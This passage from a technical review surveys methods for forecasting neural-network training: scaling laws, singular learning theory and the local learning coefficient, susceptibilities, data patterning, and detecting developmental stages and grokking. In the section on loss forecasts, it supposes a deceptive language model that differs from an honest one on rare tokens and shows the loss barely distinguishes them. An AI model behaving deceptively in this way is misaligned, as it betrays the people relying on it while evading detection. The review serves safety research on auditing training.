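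Other researchers are more optimistic about task scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a two-parameter formula directly describes accuracy for models of up to 17 billion parameters, if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network on the records of earlier training runs, using the spread of losses over individual tokens as well as the average. The network's predictions for 66 tasks had a mean error of 2.04%. These results may be compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues, who pooled results from varied conditions, because the two papers either controlled the training recipe or learned from many comparable runs.

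One can also forecast a limit instead of a score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of evaluations to estimate the accuracy that the better models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. The limits were mostly stable over time, except in mathematics, where they kept rising. A developer can use such a limit to estimate what a model might be able to do after good fine-tuning, but not to predict what that particular model will do.

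Often a developer only needs to know which of two data sets is better. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 data sets and tested how well small models predicted the ranking of the data sets at a billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried did better for the same compute. When they scored small models by the probability given to right answers, they could predict the order of more than 80% of the pairs on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the large model's compute.

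### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues (April 2026) treat such regularities as the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. The theory would predict aggregate properties of training, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Their evidence includes exact solutions for the training of simplified networks (some of which give the timing of each stage), infinitely wide networks, scaling laws, muP, and the similar internal features that different networks develop.

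One solvable case is a linearised network, which approximates the original network as long as the weights stay close to their starting values. Its output is a linear function of the weights, so training it on squared error is a least-squares problem that can be solved directly with matrix algebra. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear in this sense. If that holds generally, one could calculate the result of fine-tuning without running the gradient descent steps. But the calculation needs the gradient for every training example, which takes about as much compute as one pass through the data. It would save compute mainly for developers who train for many passes or want to compare many variants.

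Some sceptics object that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply in their paper that the success of deep learning is recent, that researchers now have many more phenomena to measure, and that other sciences also took decades. They concede that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but expect "local theories" of separate parts to be useful before then. Some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. Others expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts will stay involved for some time, and add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves.

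They don't answer the objection that training is computationally irreducible. Their closest reply is the general point that training is difficult because it is complex, but has underlying regularities. The evidence supports this for averages. Marin's forecast alone refutes the claim that nothing useful about a run can be learned with much less compute than the run itself takes.

The reply is weaker for other properties. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Researchers found the known laws by looking for quantities that follow laws, so a growing list of them is poor evidence that a property chosen for its importance will follow one. The theory also can't yet calculate a scaling law's exponent from the data and the architecture, so forecasters still have to train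 the pilot models and have no theoretical guarantee that the trend will continue.

### The critics on LessWrong

*Quick Paper Review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper makes a stronger case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful, though the reviewer isn't convinced of either. The reviewer argues that the field has mostly explained known results after the fact. The main exception is muP, which can also be derived by experiment or from a simple toy model. More importantly for safety, the reviewer objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, so it can't be used to audit one.

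A commenter concluded instead that if good theories of the learning process still explain little about leading language models, the complexity that matters is probably in the data. The commenter added that statistical physics separates properties that depend on the details of a material from those that don't. For example, almost anything behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but the stress at which a piece of metal fractures can depend on the particular piece. The reviewer replied that the failure of one theory doesn't show that another will succeed, and asked why anyone should expect an adequate explanation to exist.

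The same writer partly retracted the review in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The writer had thought of muP as one researcher's isolated achievement, but learned on further reading that it built on earlier work at Google on how signals travel through random networks. That made it part of a tradition whose predictions had held up in practice. The writer still considered it far from established that a theory could explain which features a network learns, and agreed with a commenter that muP by itself isn't relevant to safety.

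Both the criticism and the retraction seem right if we judge the programme by different aims. It has had a real success in planning training, with muP, but none in forecasting goals.

### What a loss forecast leaves open about goals

Models with equal loss can behave differently, as McCoy and colleagues' sentence classifiers did. A rough calculation for language models shows how little a rare behaviour would affect the loss. Suppose that one token in a million comes where a deceptive model and an honest one would continue differently. On those tokens, one model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.01. The difference in loss is ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5 per token, which adds 0.0000045 to the average. An error of 0.2% in a loss of 2.14 is about 0.0043, nearly a thousand times as large. A developer therefore couldn't tell which of the two models to expect, even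 from a forecast as accurate as Marin's.

If the situation never occurs in the test text, the difference in loss is exactly zero, and better pilot runs or a more exact formula wouldn't change that. The two warehouse carts are in this position while every door is yellow.

Averages can also hide more ordinary differences. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and found that extra compute improved some fields of knowledge more than others. A developer who wants to forecast performance in one field therefore has to measure that field in the pilot runs. Goals also have to be measured in the pilots, but this is harder because somebody must first find a test on which different goals lead to different behaviour, and the small models must be capable enough to show the difference.

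## The local learning coefficient and what it can predict

Two networks with the same loss can differ in how quickly the loss rises as their weights change. Singular learning theory uses this difference to calculate which of two solutions is more probable. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory with students and collaborators over about two decades, and some AI safety researchers have since adopted it.

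The theory describes Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the weights, and each training example makes some weights more probable and others less. The result is the posterior, which Mingard and colleagues approximated for very wide networks. Watanabe derived a formula for how much of the posterior lies in each region of weight space when there are many examples.

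### Weights that can change without changing the function

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which any change to the parameters changes the predictions. A straight line is one example, because changing its slope or height gives a different line. Neural networks are singular, meaning some of their weights can change without affecting the outputs. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU unit whose input is always negative. The unit always outputs zero, so the weights on its outgoing connections can take any value.

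Sometimes either of two weights can change without increasing the loss, but not both at once. Suppose a signal x passes through weights a and b in turn, contributing a × b × x to the output, and the best contribution is zero. The contribution is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. The best weights therefore form two lines, which cross at a singularity where both weights are zero.

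How much freedom the weights have depends on what the network computes. A solution that doesn't need a particular unit leaves some of that unit's weights free, so more sets of weights implement it. If the prior is spread fairly evenly over the weights, such a solution starts with more probability than one that needs a precise value for every weight.

### The definition of the coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this idea into a measure of how complex a particular solution is. They take weights at a local minimum of the loss and consider all nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. As ε becomes small, the volume of this set shrinks according to

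V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and c is a constant. (In some cases, such as the crossing point above, there is also a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε.)

With a single weight w, the volume is the width of an interval. If the loss is w², it stays below ε while w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can be between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

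| Tolerance ε | Width for w² | Width for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

Both losses have their minimum at zero, but w⁴ is flatter there, so a wider range of w keeps the loss within a small tolerance. The ratio between the two widths grows as the tolerance shrinks. Lau and colleagues also interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error, which is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

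In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet says that when a loss is a sum of squares, each square adds one half to the LLC. For example, if a model has ten weights and its loss is w₁² + … + w₈², the other two weights don't affect the loss and the LLC is 4. In a regular model with d weights, the LLC is d/2, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

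### The trade-off between loss and complexity

The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its share of the posterior, apart from a constant that is the same for every region. Watanabe's formula for it, after n training examples, is approximately

F ≈ n × L + λ × log n

where L is the lowest average loss in the region, λ is the LLC there, and log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with log n, so a simple solution can dominate when there are few examples, but a more accurate one wins eventually.

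Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC 5 higher. Their free energies are equal when 0.01 × n = 5 × log n, at about n = 4,200.

| Examples n | Gain from lower loss | Penalty for higher LLC | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simple solution |
| 3,000 | 30 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | About even |
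| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the accurate solution |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | 3 × 10²³ to 1 for the accurate solution |

Most of the probability moves within a fairly narrow range of n, which is why researchers call the change a phase transition. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can shift the transition. For example, if the prior also favoured the simple solution by a constant 2.75, the transition would come at about 4,480 examples.

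### Polygons in a toy network

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. In each example, only one of the six is nonzero. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, and the network can do this by giving each of the six inputs its own direction in a plane.

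The network's 12 connection weights are the coordinates of six arrows in that plane. The network also has six biases, numbers that it adds before applying ReLU. Chen and colleagues proved that certain arrangements where the tips of the longest arrows form a regular polygon are critical points, meaning that the gradient of the loss is zero there. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more numbers, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias, and each adds one half.

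The prior in this experiment favours smaller weights, which adds a constant of about 2.75 in favour of the pentagon. The switch should therefore come when

0.02055 × n = 1.5 × log n + 2.75

which gives n = 601. Chen and colleagues then drew samples from the posterior for different values of n, and the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. Leaving out the constant would have given about 445, so at this scale the smaller terms matter a lot.

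They also trained the network with SGD. The loss often stayed level for a while and then dropped suddenly, and the level stretches matched the polygons they had classified. The estimated LLC rose at each drop, so training moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the formula suggests. But fewer than ten of 30 runs that started near a square made any such switch.

Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon in those 30 runs, even though the formula favours the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1 for the 1,000 examples they used. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability to a distant region at once, but gradient descent moves in small steps and may have no downhill path there. Chen and colleagues therefore propose only that every switch during SGD has a matching Bayesian transition, not that every Bayesian transition has a matching switch.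 Their calculations supported this for most of the observed switches and were inconclusive for two.

The figure of 601 is a forecast, because it is calculated from the losses and coefficients without any sampling or training. But it is the number of examples at which the posterior changes, and nobody has a formula that converts this critical n into a training step. An SGD run usually passes through a fixed data set many times or reads new text at every step. For SGD, the theory gave a list of places where training might pause, but it did not predict which of them a run would visit or when.

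Even that much required knowing the competing solutions. Chen and colleagues could list them because the network has 18 parameters and strong symmetries. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a prediction would also require each solution's coefficient. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that the only known way to compute an LLC exactly is resolution of singularities, a procedure from algebraic geometry that is intractable in general.

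### Estimating the coefficient from trained weights

For larger networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Lau and colleagues' method starts from a saved checkpoint:

1. Take a gradient step on a small batch of examples, add random noise to every weight, and pull the weights slightly back towards the checkpoint.
2. Repeat this many times, discarding the first steps and recording the loss at the rest.
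3. Subtract the checkpoint's loss from the average recorded loss, and multiply the difference by n / log n.

The first two steps are a sampling procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Around a degenerate minimum, much of the noise moves the weights in directions that barely affect the loss, so the average rise in loss is small. In the one-weight examples, the average rise is ½ × (log n)/n for w² and ¼ × (log n)/n for w⁴, so multiplying by n / log n recovers their LLCs of 1/2 and 1/4. With a million training examples and an average rise of 0.001, the estimated LLC would be about 72.

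Each sampling step takes roughly as much compute as a step of SGD. A thousand steps at the batch size of the 70-billion-parameter run would use about a thousandth of that run's compute, or about $13,000 at the assumed rental price. That is cheap for inspecting a finished network, but the method requires weights that training has already produced. A developer could estimate the LLC of a pilot model or an early checkpoint, but would then need a separate argument that the estimate is informative about the final model.

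Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinear step, because their exact coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) gives exact values in another setting but leaves testing the SGLD estimator to future work.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks and found that many runs of plain SGLD diverged at the settings where its average error was near zero. A version that adapts its step size to each weight (RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD) worked over a wider range of settings. On the attention heads of a small language model, where the true values are unknown, this version failed visibly when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. There is also no proof that such samplers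 should work here, because the usual guarantees depend on assumptions that are false for deep linear networks.

Researchers therefore rely mostly on comparisons between estimates. In the toy network, the estimator gave negative values for the most degenerate squares, which is impossible for a true LLC, but still ranked the solutions correctly. Lau and colleagues found that a ResNet18 image classifier had a lower estimated LLC and better test accuracy when they used a higher learning rate or smaller batches. The training loss reached zero in most cases, so the estimate distinguished networks that the loss couldn't. Researchers have also tracked the estimated LLC during the training of small transformers to find developmental stages.

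### Objections to the theory

The most obvious objection is that developers train networks with SGD, not Bayesian learning. Murfet agrees that the step from one to the other has no rigorous justification. Hoogland treats Bayesian learning as an idealised model of SGD that researchers can use to derive predictions and test them on real networks. This is reasonable, but each prediction needs its own experiment, and the missing switch from pentagon to hexagon shows that some predictions will fail. Kwok and colleagues found that after early training, small disturbances usually no longer change which basin a run ends up in. This suggests a general reason for such failures, since a better solution in another basin may come to dominate the posterior only after SGD can no longer reach it.

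Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Watanabe's theorem holds for a fixed network as the number of examples goes to infinity. Real networks have so many weights that the theorem's error could be enormous at realistic amounts of data. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for the theorem to be accurate may grow exponentially with the number of weights.

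Vaintrob also points out that exact singularities are fragile. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001 × w² instead of w⁴. The second term dominates for very small w, so the true LLC is 1/2. But that term is larger only while w is below 0.01, where the loss is around 10⁻⁸. With n examples, the posterior spreads out to roughly where n times the loss is 1. For a million examples, that is near w = 0.03, where the w⁴ term is about nine times as large as the other, so the posterior behaves roughly as if the LLC were 1/4. It would behave as if the LLC were 1/2 only with well over 100 million examples. So the theorem, though correct, gives the wrong answer for smaller data sets.

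Vaintrob gives two more realistic cases. For networks that learn modular addition with squared error, another theory predicts the free energy, and experiments confirm the prediction. The main term of the free energy comes from all the neurons together, whose weights follow roughly the same distribution, rather than from a basin around a singularity. The second case approximates a network's weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. Singular learning theory works here if the original matrix has a few large components and the rest are exactly zero. In real networks the components shrink gradually, with no clear gap, and Vaintrob finds that the theory's formula then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

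The accurate estimates for deep linear networks don't answer this, since those networks have exact singularities by design. Vaintrob mainly criticizes the explanation, though, and thinks the measurements are valuable. He would rather describe them in terms of thermodynamics, where the estimated LLC is a heat capacity. But the estimate's usefulness as a measurement doesn't make it safe for a forecaster to put it into Watanabe's formula and calculate when a transition will happen.

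Joar Skalse argued in 2023 that the coefficient measures how complex a solution is but not what it does. Suppose that the cart that follows yellow objects has an LLC of 40 and the one that heads for loading doors has an LLC of 42. If their losses are equal, the formula favours the first, but we have to know already which LLC belongs to which cart. If both had an LLC of 40, the main terms would not favour either. Supporters of the theory can reply that a single number was never meant to identify an algorithm, and that researchers can measure many other properties of the weights around a solution.

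### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities are the main measurements of this kind. A susceptibility is the rate at which some average over the posterior changes when the training data change slightly. Researchers don't have to retrain the network to estimate it. They sample weights around a checkpoint while varying only one component, such as an attention head, and record whether the changes that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on a particular token. In symbols,

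χ = −Cov(overall loss − checkpoint's loss, loss on the token − overall loss)

where Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights. Repeating this for every head and many tokens gives a table that links parts of the network to patterns in the data.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped the tokens in such a table for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. It found 510 groups that people could interpret, and about half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This partly answers Skalse, because the groups give some information about what the network responds to, but they still describe networks that have already been trained.

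### Choosing data to change what a network learns

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use susceptibilities in the opposite direction. They choose a change in the network's structure and calculate which change to the training data should produce it.

They first targeted the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated phrases. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they found the tokens most strongly linked to this circuit, then trained new models with those tokens weighted by zero, one, two or four. The circuit barely formed at a weight of zero and formed earlier at higher weights. This is weak evidence for the theory, since one might guess without the theory that a network with no training on repeated phrases won't learn to continue them.

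The second experiment resembles the warehouse example more closely. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets are correctly nested. The training data left out sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could score perfectly on this data either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks nesting rejects them.

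Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks, some of which had learned one rule and some the other. They looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's, then added similar examples to the data. Both rules give the same answer on all the added examples, so the new data contained no direct evidence of which rule was right. They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

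| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31% |
| With added "almost nested" sequences | More networks that count | 0.4% |
| With added "almost equal" sequences | More networks that check nesting | 50% |

Both changes had the intended effect, and with the "almost nested" sequences all 100 networks learned to count. Wang and Murfet expected the "almost equal" sequences to work by raising the LLC of the counting solution, but the sequences instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, especially the nesting one. A susceptibility describes the effect of a very small change in the data, and Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes may have been too large for this approximation.

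This is one of the few cases in which the theory predicted something about what SGD would learn before the training runs. It correctly predicted whether the share of networks following each rule would rise or fall. It didn't give the original share or the size of the change. Wang and Murfet still call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

The forecast also required networks that had already learned each rule, so it took more compute than training one more network of the same size. It could save compute if developers could use susceptibilities measured on small models to choose data for large ones, but the bracket experiment didn't test this. A safety team would first need some small models that had learned the good goal and others that had learned the bad one.

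## Whether stages of training were forecast or only recognised afterwards

Wang and Murfet predicted which bracket rule would become more common, but not when a network would learn it. Timing matters because training often goes through developmental stages, periods in which a particular structure or ability forms. Once a run is over, it is fairly easy to divide it into stages, since researchers can search many measurements for one that changed at the right moment. Stating the content and the time beforehand is much harder, so it helps to distinguish three grades of success:

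- Researchers detect a stage if they identify it after it has passed, usually from saved checkpoints.
- They give a warning if they announce it during the run, before it shows in the network's performance.
- They make a full forecast if they state before the run what will form and when.

A safety team can use detection to choose which checkpoints to inspect. It could pause the run after a warning, or change the data before training starts if it had a full forecast.

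### Exact forecasts for linear networks

Full forecasts exist for some simplified networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, studied networks with several layers but no nonlinear step. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their training is still complicated because the weights of different layers multiply one another. The loss can stay level for a long time and then drop quickly.

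The correlations between inputs and outputs can be split into modes. Each mode links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and has a strength s. In data about living things, for instance, the strongest mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one birds from fish. Let u be the amount of a mode that the network has learned, which rises from near zero to s. In a network with one hidden layer, and with time measured in suitable units,

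du/dt = 2u × (s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow again at the end because u is close to s. The time needed to get from a starting value u₀ to u is

t = (1/2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

One unit of time is 1,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001. From a start of 0.001, the formula gives these times:

| Strength of the mode | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
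|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

When the network has learned half of the strongest mode, it has learned less than 1% of the weakest. The time needed to learn half of a mode depends less on the starting value than on the mode's strength. Making the starting value a thousand times smaller roughly doubles that time, to 1.90 for strength 4 and 6.91 for strength 1.

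This is a full forecast, and it can save a lot of computation. One pass through the data gives the correlations, and a standard matrix calculation gives the modes, whereas training takes thousands of passes. But the same correlations determine the final learned function, so nobody would need to train such a network to find out what it learns.

The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights keep the modes from interfering. In simulations from small random weights, learning followed the formula closely, with some delay. A network with nonlinear tanh units behaved similarly on the one task shown, though Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the task. Simon and colleagues compare solvable models like this one to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition about harder cases.

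### How the structure of the target affects timing

For nonlinear networks, the time needed can depend on whether the task has easy parts that lead to the harder ones. Suppose there are d inputs, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is one of these:

- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁z₂z₃z₄

The single product and the sum depend on the same four inputs, which the network has to find among all d. To learn the product, which is a parity, the network must find all four together, but to learn the sum it can find z₁ first, which makes z₂ easier to find, and so on.

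Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with the leap. To find it, put the terms in the order that keeps the number of new inputs per term as low as possible. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term then adds, which is 1 for the sum and 4 for the single product. They conjecture that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of SGD steps grows like

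d^(leap − 1), or like d if the leap is 1

With 100 inputs, this means on the order of 100 steps for the sum and a million for the product, each multiplied by an unknown constant.

They also trained a network with d = 100 inputs on a sum of four products, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in four stages, which took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. The theory gives the order of the stages and a rough timescale for each, so it is a full but imprecise forecast.

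The proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies to certain functions of normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks, and a modified form of SGD that trains the layers separately. It establishes the stage-by-stage pattern only when each leap is at least as hard as the ones before it.

Adding the term z₁z₂ to the single product lowers the leap from 4 to 2 and the forecast number of steps from the order of d³ to the order of d, a factor of 10,000 with 100 inputs. This fits the experiment Mixa recalled, in which a network could combine many more answers if it also received the individual ones. A developer who overlooked such a term in the data might expect an ability to take far longer than the planned run, when it would form early.

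Calculating the leap requires knowing which terms the target contains, and that is already most of what a successful run will learn. The theory therefore mainly adds the order and timing of learning. Nobody can write next-word prediction as a short sum of products.

### Features learned one at a time

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe a more general procedure for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. They call a unit dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably, and active afterwards. The procedure repeats two steps:

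1. The weights of each dormant unit move towards the direction that best matches the network's remaining error. They grow faster when the match is better, and the first unit to reach a set size becomes active.
2. The active units' weights change together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new remaining error for the dormant units.

The first step corresponds to a plateau in the loss and the second to a drop. In some cases, Kunin and colleagues derived formulas for the size of each drop and the earliest time it can happen.

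One case is the modular addition task from Furman's example, with divisor p. Each number is encoded as a shifted copy of the same list of p values. The list is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the theory predicts that the network learns the strongest wave first. In an experiment with p = 20, three waves had coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. Each wave contributes its squared coefficient divided by p to the loss, so the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, and finally to zero. The minimum waiting time from the start is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so it is 8 times as long for the second wave as for the first, and 64 times as long for the third.

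Most experiments on modular addition instead give each number a separate input. All the waves then have equal coefficients, so the rule can't be used to predict which one comes first. The order presumably depends on small differences in the starting weights.

Kunin and colleagues also applied the procedure to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. They used a simplified transformer with linear attention, which had to infer a linear relationship from N examples and apply it to a new input. Attention heads become active one at a time, and each lines up with the direction of greatest variation in the inputs that no earlier head has covered. The minimum waiting time for a direction with variance v is proportional to

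1 / (N × v²)

Halving the variance quadruples the minimum wait, and doubling the number of examples in each prompt halves it. One can therefore use the inputs' statistics and the size of the starting weights to forecast the order in which parts of this ability form and the earliest time each could form.

These formulas take almost no computation. To get accurate times, however, Kunin and colleagues ran the two-step procedure numerically from the network's own starting weights, which is itself a simulation of training and may not save much computation. Their proof that the procedure matches idealised training covers only a very simple kind of linear network. They also note that real loss curves often have no visible steps and that extending the method beyond two layers is an open problem.

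### Sudden generalisation after memorising

The small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 is the standard example of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how the finished network adds. For inputs a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

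cos(2πk × (a + b − c) / 113)

The score equals 1 when c is correct. One frequency k isn't enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99. The main network combined five frequencies, which together separate the correct answer from the others. When the researchers removed these five, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

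They then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated the restricted loss, which is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, and the excluded loss, which is its loss when those five are removed. Both changed steadily well before the network began to generalise, at around 10,000 passes through the data. The network first memorised answers, then learned the general method, and finally removed the components used for memorising. Test accuracy jumped only during the last stage.

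By the grades above, this is detection, because the researchers had to understand the finished network before they could define the measurements. In a second run, the same measurements might give a warning, but only if the new network used the same method and someone could tell which frequencies mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

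Other research on grokking comes closer to a forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one, under a penalty on large weights. From this they predicted two new effects, though not exactly when they would occur, and then confirmed them. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised loses that ability when training continues on too little data. In "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement stops partway.

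*Omnigrok* (2022) traces grokking to the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training data perfectly, but the test loss is low only within a narrower range of sizes, and training may take a long time to reach that range. Holding the weights at a fixed size almost eliminated the delay in generalising. Someone who knows the right size can therefore predict before a run whether a long delay is likely, but finding that size may take several runs.

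### Warnings from the start of the loss curve

A warning is more useful if it doesn't require understanding the finished network. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for such a warning in the training loss. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on addition modulo 97, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). In one run, the network had memorised the training data by step 300 but took about 7,000 steps to generalise.

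For each combination, one map showed how strongly the loss oscillated over the first 400 steps, and another showed accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. The two maps looked similar, which suggests that a developer could abandon unpromising runs after 4% of the training. The oscillations would indicate that a run is going to generalise, but not when.

The evidence is weak, because the main comparison is a visual similarity between two maps, with no count of correct predictions and false alarms. High learning rates also produced oscillations without grokking. In addition, Notsawo and colleagues fitted a formula for the step at which a network generalises,

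step = a × r^(−γ) + b

where r is the share of all possible examples used for training, and a, b and γ are fitted numbers. This formula can give a time before a new run, but only after someone has trained enough similar networks to fit it.

Networks learning parity can make steady progress while the loss curve stays flat. In the tasks studied in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), networks had to find the few bits that determined the answer, for example 3 out of 50. For most network designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly.

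SGD seems to have made gradual progress rather than searching at random until it got lucky. In a million trials, no network succeeded unusually early, as some would have if the search were random. The time needed also depended mostly on the starting weights. When the researchers kept those fixed and changed only the examples, the loss curves were very similar. Their theoretical explanation is that, from the outset, the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits, and training gradually amplifies this difference.

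The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of bits, with a larger exponent when more bits were relevant. This relationship could be used to make a rough forecast for a larger problem. But the exponent increased for the largest problems, so someone who extrapolated from small ones would have expected learning to happen earlier than it did.

### Stages in small transformers

Researchers usually don't know beforehand what a language model will learn. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for stages using a measurement that doesn't depend on any particular ability. They estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints and treated points where its curve briefly levelled off as boundaries between stages.

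One study examined a language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. The curve of the local learning coefficient (LLC) divided each training run into five stages.

| Model | Steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predictions based on the current word alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Use of word position, and common phrases of three or four tokens |
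| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Heads that continue repeated phrases, and better in-context learning |
| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | The best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | In-context learning |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Worse performance on unusually large inputs, while many weights shrink to zero |
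| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | More of the same, spreading to earlier layers |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change |

Eight of the ten stages therefore matched a change the researchers could identify. Seven of these involved the model's behaviour, while the evidence for the language model's third stage was mainly a change in its attention heads. The researchers looked for changes after they knew where the boundaries were, so the match isn't entirely independent confirmation. They also say they may have missed other changes.

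This method also detects stages rather than predicting them. They smoothed the whole LLC curve before locating its plateaus, and then had to work out what happened in each stage. Used during a run, the method might show that something was changing, but a safety team would still have to find out what.

One observation suggests that early warning might be possible. The attention heads that later continued repeated phrases began to work together during the second stage, before the outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

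Runs with other seeds went through similar stages, so someone who had completed one run could probably forecast the order of stages in the next run of the same design. Theory would have been less reliable, because the standard examples in singular learning theory and the theory of linear networks describe movement from simple to complex solutions, whereas the LLC, a measure of complexity, fell in the language model's third stage and in the regression model's third and fourth. A fall in the LLC at the same loss is compatible with Watanabe's formula, but nobody had a full theoretical account of these stages.

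### Forecasting when an ability will appear

On some tasks, models perform at chance until they are good enough, and then start to improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast when this improvement will start, using weaker models that still fail. Their method relies on the fact that a model fine-tuned on a task begins to succeed earlier in pre-training than one given only a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves that point earlier still.

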